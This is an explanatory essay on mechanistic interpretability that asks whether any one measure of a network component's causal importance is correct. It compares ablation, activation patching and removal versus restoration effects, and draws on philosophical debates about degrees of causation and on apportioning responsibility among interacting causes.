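# Is There One Correct Measure of a Component's Causal Importance in a Neural Network?

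## What an importance score measures

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. It takes an input, such as a sentence, and computes an output layer by layer. In a language model, the output is a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. An automatic training procedure sets the weights, not a programmer, so the finished network comes with no description of what each part does. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out such a description from the internal computation. Researchers in this field often start by scoring the parts of the network by how much each matters to some behaviour, and then look closely at the parts with the highest scores.

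Importance scores have uses besides explanation. Someone correcting a wrong fact in a model needs to know where to edit, someone making a model smaller needs to know which parts can be removed with little harm to performance, and an auditor needs to know which parts to watch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, discusses editing, steering and monitoring as ways this kind of knowledge might make models safer. But the scores in use often rank the same parts differently. One of them may be correct and the others mistaken or approximate, or they may measure different things under one name.

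### Altering one part of a network

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes a small network with three equations: H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂). X is the input, Y is the output, and H₁ and H₂ are the activations, the numbers that the layers in between compute. These equations form a standard causal model, in which each quantity follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and an intervention overrides one rule while leaving the others in place. The network has no internal randomness, so the same input and intervention always give the same output. Unlike an epidemiologist, who can't observe the same patient's life both with and without smoking, a researcher who has the network's weights can repeatedly rerun it on the same sentence with one part changed. Missing data is therefore rarely why two importance scores disagree.

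A component is any part of a network that can be altered separately. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, lists attention heads (units that carry information from one position in the text to another), MLP blocks (layers that process each position by itself) and features from sparse autoencoders (patterns of activity that a helper network learns to identify). *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides the weights themselves into pieces and gives each a "causal importance" between 0 and 1. This number limits how much of a piece can be deleted. A piece with importance 0 can be shrunk by any amount or removed entirely, while a piece with importance 1 must stay whole. Most other methods use the phrase for a different kind of quantity, the size of an effect.

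The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's output with a value that carries no information about the current input. The researcher runs the network normally, then runs it again on the same input with the component's output replaced, usually by zero or by its average over many inputs. The later layers compute from the new value, and the resulting change in the network's output is the component's score. Zero is a slightly odd choice because, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, it has no special meaning for an activation. Zeroing can also disturb the network in ways that ordinary running never would, according to the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025).

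Activation patching takes the replacement value from another input instead. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the network on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and note the output.
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but give one component its stored Eiffel Tower activation.

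If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. The researcher repeats the last run for every component of interest. She can also do the reverse, putting Colosseum activations into the Eiffel Tower run to see which ones move the answer away from Paris.

To measure how far an answer has moved, she needs an output metric, a single number computed from the network's output. A common choice is the difference between two logits, in this case the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Logits are the raw scores that the network converts into output probabilities. Zhang and Nanda rescale the change so that 0 corresponds to the plain Colosseum run and 1 to the plain Eiffel Tower run. Other researchers use the probability of the right answer, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the whole set of output probabilities has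 shifted.

Barez and colleagues put ablation and patching into one formula. For a set of components S and an input x, the effect is

s(S, x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S replaced)),

where f is the network and M is the output metric. The replacement value can be zero, an average or an activation from another run, and everything outside S computes as usual. "As usual" includes reacting to the change. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that later components can partly make up for a missing attention head, so the measured effect reflects the head and the response of the rest of the network together.

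### Two exact and opposite rankings

Three components are enough to show how scores come apart. Call them A, B and C, and let a, b and c each be 1 when the component is active and 0 when a replacement value has taken its place. The output is

5(a + b − ab) + 2c.

The bracket works as an "or". It equals 1 when A, B or both are active, so once one is active, activating the other adds nothing. C adds 2 whether or not A and B are active. A and B could be two attention heads that can each copy the right name into the answer, and C could be a head that helps a little by another route. To keep the arithmetic simple, none of the three affects the others.

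| Active components | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 5 |
| B | 5 |
| C | 2 |
| A and B | 5 |
| A and C | 7 |
| B and C | 7 |
| A, B and C | 7 |

The last row is the case to explain, where all three components are active and the output is 7. A component's removal effect is the change in the output when its value is replaced and everything else starts from its actual state. Removing A leaves the output at 7 because B compensates, so A's removal effect is 0. B's is also 0, because A compensates when B is removed. Removing C lowers the output to 5, so C's removal effect is 2.

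The measurement can also start from the opposite case, where every component has its replacement value and the output is 0. A component's restoration effect is the change in output when only that component gets its actual value back. This effect is 5 for A, 5 for B, and 2 for C.

Measured by removal, C is the most important component and A and B have no importance. Measured by restoration, A and B rank highest and C ranks last. The rankings are opposite even though every number is exact and every variable is observed. Barez and colleagues include both measurements, which they call necessity and sufficiency and express as fractions of the full output, in their proposed standard for evaluating interpretability claims. A has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 5/7, and C has 2/7 on both.

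Neither set of scores adds up to the output of 7. The removal effects sum to 2 and the restoration effects to 12. Although A and B each have a removal effect of 0, removing both lowers the output by 5, because A and B interact. A's marginal effect, the difference it makes given a particular setting of the other components, is 5 when B is inactive and 0 when B is active. The removal and restoration effects are a component's marginal effects in the two extreme cases, when all the other components are active and when none are. C doesn't interact with any other component, so its two scores are equal.

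The example is tiny but realistic. Heimersheim and Nanda use the same "or" structure to describe backup heads in language models, which take over when another head fails. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the two directions of patching can rank the heads of real models quite differently.

### The blanks in the question

So "how important is A?" has no answer until somebody says how the other components are set. That is one blank in the question, and there are at least four more: on which inputs, replaced by what, measured how and averaged how. (The division into components is a choice too, which Erramilli treats as a hypothesis on the experimenter's part.)

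Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result holds only for the kind of prompts that produced it. A head that helps to recall landmarks may do nothing for arithmetic. Even when the sentence is fixed, what the experiment can find depends on the replacement value. In their example, "The Colosseum is in", patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence picks out the components that register the language, while patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" picks out those that deal with the landmark. Ablation controls for neither language nor landmark, so it flags components that matter for either reason or for some other.

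Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, gives an exact version of a related point for a simplified network in which each component adds a contribution to the output. Patching a component changes the output by the difference between its contributions on the two inputs, while deleting it changes the output by its full contribution on the current input. A component that adds 3 on both inputs therefore has a patching effect of 0 and a deletion effect of 3. The paper is a single-author preprint about an idealised model, but the result follows from the definitions in a short step that is easy to check.

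The choice of output metric can hide or reveal an effect. Suppose a component raises the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" by the same amount. The difference between the two logits doesn't change, but the probability of both words rises at the expense of all others. Nanda uses this cancellation deliberately in *Attribution Patching*. His prompts ask whether John or Mary received a bag, and taking the difference between the two names' logits removes the effect of components that only recognise that the next word should be a name.

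Averaging a component's effect across prompts can hide large effects that cancel out. If a component raises the metric by 3 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 3 on the other half, its average effect, as Barez and colleagues define it, is zero. They also define a coverage score, the share of prompts on which the effect reaches some threshold in either direction. With a threshold of 1, this component's coverage is 100 per cent.

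Asiaee proposes to write every reported score as an average over a stated population of inputs and a stated population of interventions, and shows how much the choice of interventions can matter. One of his tests compares a small digit-recognition network with a compressed copy that keeps half of the units in one layer. In both networks, he replaces some of the units' values with their values on another image, then checks whether the networks still give the same answer. When each unit has a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, they agree about 98 per cent of the time. At a 50 per cent chance, they agree about 56 per cent of the time. The claim that the copy behaves like the original is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the interventions. This test measures how faithful a copy is, not how important a component is, but importance scores need the same specification.

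### What "a single correct measure" could mean

In its weakest sense, "one correct measure" means that each fully specified question has one answer. This is not really in dispute, and for a network it is close to trivial, because once every detail of the question is specified, running the experiment produces a number. If the average covers more prompts than anyone can run, the researcher has to estimate it from a sample, but the quantity is still well defined and estimating it is an ordinary statistical problem. Some existing work already reflects this. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (networks that grade another model's answers), pairs two directions of patching with two questions: which components must be intact, and which components flip the verdict on their own. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi,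 Mueller and colleagues (2026) want every interpretability claim to name its estimand, the quantity that would answer the question of interest, because they find that the evidence offered often answers a different question from the one the claim implies.

The dispute concerns two stronger claims. One is that a single measure serves every purpose, so people who explain, edit, shrink or audit a model should all use the same scores. The running example counts against this view. Someone who wants to delete one component without lowering the output needs the measure that gives A a score of 0. Someone who wants to know which component can produce most of the output on its own needs the measure that gives A a score of 5. A defender could answer that a compromise will do for both, and compromises do occur in practice. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026)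 presents activation patching as "the gold standard" and ranks components by the mean of their scores in the two directions. In that study the top component comes first in both directions, so averaging does not change its rank. In the running example, the same averaging gives A and B 2.5 each and C 2. No single experiment on A returns 2.5, since A always adds either 5 or nothing, and the mean would give neither person the score they need.

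The other claim is that different purposes need different scores, but only one of those scores measures importance, while the rest measure something else worth knowing. This is harder to refute with an example, because it is partly a claim about what the word "importance" ought to mean. Some practitioners lean this way. Nanda regards a component's being sufficient to restore an answer as "much stronger evidence" than its merely mattering, though he finds both informative. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that the field's default is the opposite experiment, which breaks a working run. Some researchers hope to use axioms to settle the matter in favour of the Shapley value, which averages a component's marginal effect over all orders in which the components could be switched on. Philosophers had already argued over whether being necessary for an outcome or being sufficient for it makes something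 more of a cause.

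## Whether one cause can be more of a cause than another

Most philosophical theories of causation address the yes-or-no question of whether one event was a cause of another. Some philosophers also ask whether one cause can be more of a cause than another, and if so, what makes it more. They argue mainly about token causation, where something causes a particular event, such as the breaking of one bottle, rather than type causation, which holds between kinds of events, as when smoking causes heart disease.

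### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

On the simplest counterfactual theory, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. This is the removal effect with only two possible values, and it gives the wrong answer when a backup would have produced the same outcome. In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2000) describes Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the place where the bottle used to be. Suzy's throw clearly caused the bottle to shatter, but the simple theory implies that it didn't, because Billy's rock would otherwise have shattered the bottle a moment later.

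Lewis's remedy is to consider many changes to the cause, not only its removal. He uses "alteration" to mean a version of an event, or a close substitute for it, specified down to the exact time and manner. C influences E if E would have been different under at least some of a substantial range of "not-too-distant" alterations of C. If Suzy's rock had been heavier, or if she had thrown it sooner or aimed at the neck, the bottle would have shattered differently. The same changes to Billy's throw, with Suzy's kept fixed, would have left the shattering almost exactly the same.

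Lewis writes that influence "admits of degree in a rough and multidimensional way". The degree depends on how many alterations of the cause there are, how varied they are, how distant they are from one another and especially from what actually happened, and how much the resulting versions of the effect differ. He needs degrees because, strictly speaking, Billy's throw has some influence too. The gravity of Billy's rock pulls very slightly on Suzy's, as does a distant planet's. When people say that Suzy's throw was a cause and Billy's wasn't, they are treating a large difference of degree as a difference of kind, which Lewis thinks is harmless.

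Lewis gives no rule for combining the answers to his questions. Suppose small changes to one cause each shift the effect a little, while another cause makes no difference until someone changes it drastically, and then makes an enormous one. Which has more influence depends on how much weight each question gets. Lewis also leaves open which alterations are relevant. In another of his examples, a fielder catches a ball that was heading for a high wall with a window behind it. Whether the catch kept the window intact depends on whether a ball that clears the wall is a relevant alteration, and Lewis says we may be in a mood to think so or not. A researcher who picks a replacement value must similarly decide how far it should be from the actual value.

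Lewis's theory does not settle whether A and B in the running example are causes. Suzy's case has an answer because her rock hit first, but A and B play identical roles. Lewis sets such symmetrical cases aside because it is unclear whether to call each of the two a cause or neither, though the pair together can still count as one. If we apply his definition anyway, A has no influence, because with b fixed at 1 the bracket becomes a + 1 − a, which is 1 whatever the value of a. By symmetry, B has none either, so only C has any influence, which agrees with the removal effects.

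### Oxygen and lightning

Later writers have tried to make "more of a cause" measurable. *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute to Its Writing?* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) surveys the proposed measures, which include closeness in time to the effect, the amount of energy passed on, and the strength of a causal power. The two main approaches use degrees of necessity and of sufficiency.

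A cause's degree of necessity is how much of a difference it made, usually expressed as how much less probable the effect would have been without it. Baron and colleagues give Robert Northcott's work as an example. Degree of sufficiency is how close the cause came to being enough for the effect, and their example is Alex Kaiserman's work. Kaiserman doesn't think causation itself comes in degrees. In his view, several events cause an outcome collectively, as several people might surround a tree, and it makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded the tree more than Bob did. But Alice may have contributed more to surrounding it, and one event may likewise contribute more to causing an outcome.

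The two measures rank the causes differently when lightning starts a forest fire that a careless smoker might well have started anyway. If the chance of a fire was 90 per cent with both oxygen and lightning, 40 per cent without the lightning and zero without the oxygen (the figures are invented), then removing the oxygen would have lowered the chance by 90 points and removing the lightning by 50. Oxygen therefore has the higher degree of necessity. Lightning has the higher degree of sufficiency, because a lightning strike makes a fire very likely, whereas forests always contain oxygen and seldom burn.

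The judgement about sufficiency assumes that oxygen is present, because lightning can't start a forest fire without it. The restoration effect assumes no such background, so lightning and oxygen would both score zero. The restoration effect is therefore one of several versions of degree of sufficiency, just as the removal effect is one version of degree of necessity.

### Sartorio's argument that degrees are an illusion

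In the ethics of war, some writers hold that a person's liability to attack depends on how much he or she contributed to an unjust threat, and that civilians are immune because they contribute very little. Sartorio (2020), in *More of a Cause?*, thinks that this rests on a mistake about causation. In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, a short summary of her article, she sets out the argument in two premises:

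1. If causal contributions came in degrees, there would be several equally plausible criteria for measuring them.
2. These criteria sometimes give conflicting verdicts, and no principled ground exists for choosing between the verdicts, which is unacceptable.

She concludes that causal contributions do not come in degrees. She concentrates on two criteria, how close a cause comes to being necessary and how close it comes to being sufficient.

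Two shooting cases show how the sufficiency and necessity criteria conflict. Sara Bernstein gives the neatest version, and Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs (2024) note in *Graded causation and moral responsibility* that Sartorio uses a similar pair. In both cases, two assassins, unaware of each other, shoot the same victim at the same time. In the first, a single bullet is enough to kill, so each shot is sufficient for the death and neither is necessary. In the second, the victim is unusually hardy and dies only because both bullets hit, so each shot is necessary and neither is sufficient. An assassin contributes more to the death in the first case by the sufficiency criterion, but in the second by the necessity criterion. Sartorio writes of her own version that she is "at a loss about what to say".

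The assassins example compares two separate events, but the same conflict arises within a single event. In Sartorio's example, the question is whether the black beans or the cilantro contributes more to a bean dish. The beans make up much of the dish but any other beans would have done, while the cilantro is a small ingredient that no other herb could replace. In the running example, component A is like the beans because it can supply 5 by itself, but B would have done just as well. C is like the cilantro because nothing else supplies its 2.

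Sartorio argues that it makes no sense to ask whether one cause is more of a cause than another, because being a cause means joining with other causes to bring something about, and that is not a matter of degree. On her view, the appearance of degrees is like an optical illusion, which a good theory should explain instead of accepting.

Her argument depends heavily on there being no principled ground for a choice, and Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs believe they have found one. They ask what degrees of causation are for, and focus on their use in assigning moral responsibility. Suppose that ten units of chemicals in a river will kill off a species of fish, and that one company dumps nine units and another dumps one. Both were necessary, yet the company that dumped nine seems more responsible. Now suppose that several companies each dump ten units. A company should not become less responsible because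 others also polluted the river. The necessity criterion gives the nine-unit and one-unit companies the same maximum score, and it lowers every company's score as more polluters arrive. The sufficiency criterion avoids both problems, so they adopt it and conclude that the assassins contribute more when one bullet is enough.

Not everyone shares Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs's intuition about added polluters. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern judge that each voter bears less responsibility for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs answer that behaviour may seem more excusable when many others do the same, but that this reflects norms rather than causes.

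Even if they are right, they have a reason to use the sufficiency criterion for assigning responsibility, and other purposes can favor the opposite choice. If the running example had no component B, A's removal effect and restoration effect would both be 5. Adding B lowers the removal effect to 0 and leaves the restoration effect at 5. Someone assigning credit may regard that fall as a defect in the removal effect, but someone deciding what to delete needs to know that removing A alone now has no effect.

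### Using the graded facts directly

Baron and colleagues also reject degrees of token causation, but they start from the reasons people give for believing in them. The one they take most seriously, which they call the Practice Argument, is that causation must come in degrees because some of our reasonable practices would be unreasonable if it didn't. Examples of such practices are blaming a texting driver more than an attentive one and asking which policy contributed most to the deaths in a pandemic. Baron and colleagues accept that the practices are reasonable but deny that they depend on degrees of causation.

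Baron and colleagues borrow a case from Sartorio in which three people each release ten litres of toxic liquid near a lake. All of the first person's liquid pollutes the lake, all of the second's evaporates, and a single drop of the third's gets in. The first person is more to blame than the third. One explanation is that he was more of a cause of the pollution. Another is that he caused more pollution, in which case the effect comes in degrees while causation itself is a yes-or-no matter. They claim only that the second explanation is at least as good.

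The size of the effect does not always decide who is more to blame. If one company director loses a million dollars through ordinary carelessness and another loses a hundred thousand through gross negligence, the second may well be more liable for the bankruptcy that follows. Negligence itself comes in degrees, and a court can use those to compare the directors. In general, anyone who holds that one event was more of a cause than another should be able to explain why, perhaps by saying that it was more necessary or closer to sufficient. That explanation can support the judgement of blame directly, without appealing to degrees of causation. Baron and colleagues call this "cutting out the middleman", and they expect it to work for scientific explanation too.

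As they admit, this shows only that we could do without degrees, not that we should. By similar reasoning one could replace causation with counterfactual dependence, which hardly anyone wants to do. For a reason to drop degrees they turn to an imagined account of how they wrote their own paper. One author had the idea without which there might have been no paper, but did almost no work. Another put in most of the hours, on tasks that anybody could have done, such as the bibliography. A third wrote most of the words. The author with the idea scores highest on necessity, the one who put in the hours perhaps on sufficiency, and the third on words. Each fact matters for something, such as who deserves thanks or who ought to do the revisions. Calling one of them *the* degree of causation would imply that it matters more than the others in general, and Baron and colleagues see no reason to think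 that any of them does. (They also argue, from a theorem about voting, that the measures cannot be merged into one acceptable ranking.)

Only part of this proposal applies to the running example. Asking how much of the effect each cause produced works for the lake because litres add up. But in the output of 7, C accounts for 2, and A and B account for the other 5 without either having a definite share, so "how much of the output did A cause?" is no clearer than "how much of a cause was A?". Using the graded facts directly does work, because each user can consult the removal or the restoration effect without calling it importance. Both scores are good measurements, and on this view the mistake is to treat one of them as *the* importance of the component.

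### Degrees without a single scale

Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, replied to Sartorio before Baron and colleagues joined the debate, partly to clarify the thesis. "Degree of causation" can mean how one cause compares with another, how much a cause did in its own right, or how strongly an effect was caused, so that rain could be more caused on one day than on another. Demirtas defends the comparative sense and leaves the last aside.

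His answer to the assassins example is that conflicting criteria do not show that something is an illusion. Utilitarians and Kantians sometimes disagree about whether an act is right, but few people infer that rightness doesn't exist. Theories of causation even conflict over what counts as a cause, and people don't conclude from this that causation is an illusion. For example, failing to do something usually can't be a cause on a theory that requires a transfer of energy, but it can be on a counterfactual theory.

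The comparison with ethics is weaker than it seems. A utilitarian and a Kantian disagree about the act, and each thinks the other is wrong. But two people can agree about everything that happened in the forest, including how necessary the oxygen was and how close to sufficient the lightning was, and still disagree about which was more of a cause. It is hard to say what either would be wrong about. Demirtas can still object that denying degrees would mean giving up questions that historians and doctors ask, such as whether nationalism was more of a cause of the First World War than militarism, or which treatment did more. Baron and colleagues would rephrase these questions instead of abandoning them. Demirtas also defends only the existence of degrees, not a particular way of measuring them, so he could win the argument with Sartorio without there being a single correct score.

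Goh (2023), in *It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees*, attacks a different part of Sartorio's case, arguing that Sartorio's resources are not enough to explain away such a widespread appearance. Goh also defends an "incommensurable" view of degrees, on which contributions can differ in several respects, with no common scale for weighing one respect against another.

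Kaiserman reached a similar position in 2018. Someone who calls one thing more of a cause than another might mean that it made more of a difference, that it came closer to making one, or something else. He wrote that none of these measures is better than the others, apart from their applications. Baron and colleagues reply that the pluralist still has to explain why all of these are degrees of *causation*. If causation is one thing, say counterfactual dependence, it is unclear why the amount of energy transferred should be a degree of it. If each measure has its own kind of causation, there will be many more kinds than the two, difference-making and production, that Ned Hall proposed in a well-known defence of pluralism. This is a fair challenge to a theory of what causation is, but it matters much less to someone who just needs a useful number, whether or not it is called a degree of causation.

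Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, take this practical approach and say they are not offering a metaphysical theory. They think their opponents rely too much on examples with two or three causes. Many sciences deal with far more causes than that, and the hard part is choosing among them. A well-known map of influences on obesity has 108 factors and about 300 links between them, and a list of everything that played some part would not be much use. Someone with diabetes who wants to avoid another episode of low blood sugar needs to know whether yesterday's exercise or this morning's insulin did more to cause the last one. Christopher Merck and Kleinberg developed ways to quantify how such a factor affected the probability, timing and intensity of an episode, and users can choose whichever of the three matters to them.

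Illari and colleagues argue that degrees of causation can be useful even if there is no single correct way to measure them. For example, nutritionists score diets in several ways and still agree that a poor diet causes chronic disease. They also cite an experiment by Kleinberg and Jessecae Marsh across 16 subject areas, in which people made better decisions when told only the cause relevant to the decision than when given a complex causal model. People given the most complex models did no better than those given no information. Illari and colleagues do agree with Sartorio and with Baron and colleagues that degrees of causation cannot settle degrees of moral responsibility.

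Similarly, a researcher facing thousands of components may need only a rough ranking to decide where to look first. But the diet scores are a favourable example, because a very bad diet scores badly on all of them. Having several measures does little harm when they roughly agree about what comes first. Removal and restoration effects disagree in the running example and in some of the real models that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested.

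### How people rate causes

Illari and colleagues also appeal to psychology. In a typical experiment, people read a short story and mark on a scale how far they agree that one event caused another. Many choose values between the two ends, which one would not expect if they thought of causation as all or nothing. Baron and colleagues suspect that people who choose the middle of the scale are unsure whether the event was a cause at all. They cite O'Neill and colleagues (2022), who found that people gave middling ratings with low confidence and extreme ratings with high confidence.

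Illari and colleagues read the same work differently. In its second experiment, which involved businesses dumping waste, the researchers varied the number of businesses and whether one was enough to cause contamination. When more businesses contributed, people rated each as less of a cause but were no less confident, and some were completely certain that a business was a weak cause. The study concluded, as Illari and colleagues quote it, that people give graded answers "both when they think a cause is weak and when they are uncertain". Both findings can be true, because confidence may be lower on average in the middle of the scale even if many answers there are confident. But the doubt explanation requires nearly all of the gradation to reflect uncertainty, and the second experiment counts against that.

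Other experiments support the same conclusion. Barbara Spellman told participants exactly how much each event had changed the probability of an outcome, which left little to be unsure about, and their ratings rose with the size of the change. Illari and colleagues add that such patterns hold across different scales and wordings, so they are unlikely to come from the questionnaire alone. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs are more cautious, first because many of these surveys ask how far people agree with "A caused B", not whether A was more of a cause than B. Second, they point out that people's habits of speech don't show which concept they ought to use. Some surveys do ask directly to what degree one thing caused another, but the second objection applies to those too.

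The evidence that people grade token causes is fairly good, then, but it is much weaker support for any one measure, because the grades depend on how the causes combine. If a prize requires both rolling a six and tossing heads, people give more of the credit to the six, which was less likely. If either of two events would have been enough and both happen, they give more credit to the more likely one. In experiments about a cooking contest that a team could win with a single high score, people gave each of three high scorers a lower rating than they gave a lone high scorer. Their ratings fell as redundant causes were added, but Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs hold that a cause's contribution should not fall in this way.

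### One input or many

Baron and colleagues object only to degrees of token causation, causation between particular events. They find it plausible that smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity is in the UK population, which is a claim about type causation. Whether their objections apply to an importance score therefore depends on which kind of causation the score measures. Demirtas defends degrees of both kinds.

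A score from one prompt supports a token causal claim, which is a claim about a single event. If patching a head changes the answer to "The Colosseum is in" from Rome to Paris, the result describes that run of the network. An average over a dataset is closer to a general claim about the effects of smoking, and both depend on the population studied. Suppose that A and C are active on every input in a dataset but B is active on only some of them. Removing A has an effect of 5 where B is inactive and no effect where B is active. If B is active on 60 per cent of the inputs, A's average removal effect is 2, the same as C's. At 80 per cent A's average falls to 1, and at 20 per cent it rises to 4, while C's stays at 2. Whether A ranks above, below or level with C therefore depends on which inputs the researcher collected.

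This doesn't count against the average, because type claims are supposed to be about a population. But moving to the type level doesn't produce a single measure. A's average restoration effect is 5 however often B is active, so the two directions still give different values. Baron and colleagues allow that type causes can differ in strength, but that doesn't imply that one formula measures that strength.

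A dataset average can also mislead when applied to a single case. Illari and colleagues point out that the same meal can raise one person's blood sugar and lower another's, so you can't tell from the population average what lunch did to a particular patient. Lewis similarly warns against confusing what generally helps to bring about a result with what caused it this time. A move that usually helps a player in a contest may provoke the reply that beats him, and Lewis counts the move among the causes of his defeat. In the dataset where B is active on 60 per cent of inputs, A's average of 2 is not its removal effect on any input. An auditor who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer needs the score from that run, while someone deciding which components to delete from a model that will handle many inputs will find the average more useful.

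## Redundancy and interaction between components

A's average removal effect depended on how often B was active, while C's was always 2, because C's effect adds to those of the other components and A's interacts with B's. Causes whose effects add each have a definite share of the joint effect, but when causes interact, part of the effect belongs to the combination, and dividing that part among them requires a further rule.

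Sober (2010, first published in 1988) begins *Apportioning causal responsibility* by asking whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. The question is sensible in classical physics, because the total force is the sum of the gravitational force, given by Newton's law, and the electrical force, given by Coulomb's law. Suppose gravity pulls with a force of 3 units and electricity pulls in the same direction with a force of 2. Each force makes the same difference whether or not the other is present, so its removal and restoration effects agree, and gravity accounts for three fifths of the total. If gravity instead pulled down with 5 units and electricity pulled up with 2, percentages would be awkward, because gravity would account for 167 per cent of the net force, but the amount each force contributed would still be definite.

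For two causes that can each be on or off, a short formula covers every case. Let a and b be 1 or 0, as before. The outcome is always

k + pa + qb + rab,

where k is the outcome with both causes off, p is what the first cause adds alone, q is what the second adds alone, and r is the extra gain or loss when both are on. The joint effect is p + q + r. The restoration effects are p and q, so their sum leaves r out. The removal effects are p + r and q + r, so their sum counts r twice. If r is zero, all the measures agree, as they do for the two forces. Otherwise, someone has to decide who gets r, and the four possible outcomes don't determine the answer. For A and B in the running example, p and q are 5 and r is −5. Their joint effect is 5, but their removal effects sum to 0 and their restoration effects to 10.

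### Shares that exceed 100 per cent

A positive r produces the opposite problem. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, use published rates of lung cancer among workers: 0.12 per cent with neither smoking nor asbestos exposure, 0.95 per cent with smoking alone, 0.67 per cent with asbestos alone and 4.51 per cent with both. Without smoking, the risk for workers with both exposures would fall from 4.51 to 0.67 per cent, so smoking was necessary for about 85 per cent of the cancers in that group. By the same calculation, asbestos was necessary for about 79 per cent, which brings the total to 164 per cent.

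The arithmetic is correct. If neither exposure ever prevents cancer and no hidden factor distorts the rates, between 67 and 79 per cent of these cancers needed both exposures, and each of those cancers counts once for smoking and once for asbestos. To get shares that add up to 100 per cent, Luo and colleagues sort patients into causal types, such as "needed both" and "either was enough", and apply a rule that divides responsibility within each type. They try four rules on the same rates:

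| Rule | Smoking (%) | Asbestos (%) | Background (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active causes share equally | 51.8 | 45.6 | 2.7 |
| More weight on background | 32.6 | 30.1 | 37.4 |
| Smoking-oriented | 61.2–62.4 | 35.2–36.5 | 2.4 |
| Workplace-oriented | 40.2–41.4 | 56.2–57.4 | 2.4 |

Three of the rules rank smoking first, and the fourth ranks asbestos first. Some of this difference comes from judgments about blame. The workplace-oriented rule gives asbestos 20 per cent of the responsibility even for cancers that depended only on smoking, because the exposure made the workplace hazardous. But a rule that counted only active causes would still have to divide responsibility for the cancers that needed both exposures. Changing that division from 50–50 to 60–40 would move about seven or eight percentage points from one exposure to the other.

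Luo and colleagues cannot observe which type a patient belongs to, so some of their results are ranges. In a network, researchers could determine the type exactly by running all four combinations, but they would still have to decide how to divide the interaction between the components.

Whether two causes interact can also depend on the scale used to measure their effects. Together, the two exposures add 4.39 percentage points to the risk, far more than the 1.38 points their separate effects add up to. But they multiply the baseline risk by about 38, slightly less than the 44 obtained by multiplying their separate effects. Changing a network's output metric from logits to probabilities can likewise change whether its components interact.

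### Noising and denoising

Heimersheim and Nanda call the two directions of patching noising and denoising. Noising runs the model on the clean prompt, whose answer the researcher wants to explain, but replaces a component's value with the one from a corrupted prompt. This tests whether the component was necessary for the answer. Denoising puts the clean value into the corrupted run and tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the answer.

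Which components a researcher finds depends on how they combine. Suppose components P and Q feed a third component, G, and only G feeds the output. If G is an AND gate, it is active only when both P and Q are. Noising either one breaks the answer, but denoising either one alone does nothing, because the other still has its corrupted value. If G is an OR gate, it is active when at least one of them is. Noising P alone does nothing, because Q keeps G active, while denoising P alone is enough to restore the answer.

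| Gate | Components found by noising | Components found by denoising |
|---|---|---|
| AND | P, Q and G | G only |
| OR | G only | P, Q and G |

If the bracket in the running example were an "and", the output would be 5ab + 2c. A and B would then each have a removal effect of 5 and a restoration effect of 0, the reverse of their actual scores. So neither removal nor restoration is more sensitive in general. If only one is used, a score of zero could mean that a component is irrelevant or that it belongs to the kind of gate that procedure misses.

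Another difference between the two directions comes from the order of the layers. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer reads the two together and raises the logit for "Prize". Noising shows that the head, the neuron and the representations of both words are all necessary. Denoising finds only the neuron, and restoring it restores the whole answer because its clean value already reflects the head's output. A late component can therefore get a high sufficiency score partly because of what earlier components computed. This can't happen in the running example, where no component affects another.

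### How common each kind of gate is

Because the two procedures miss different things, researchers can combine them to tell the gates apart. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, do this for connections in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They look for a circuit, a small set of connections that can carry out a task. One task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They search once by noising and once by denoising. A connection found only by noising counts as part of an AND gate, one found only by denoising as part of an OR gate, and one found by both as additive.

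To check the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much of its effect on the output remained, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Removing either connection in an OR pair reduced the effect only from 0.28 to 0.27. Removing one connection reduced it from 0.50 to 0.04 or less for an AND pair, and from 0.65 to about half that for an additive pair. These single removals partly repeat the test used to sort the connections, so they are less informative than the finding that the OR pair has a sizeable effect together even though neither connection seems to matter separately.

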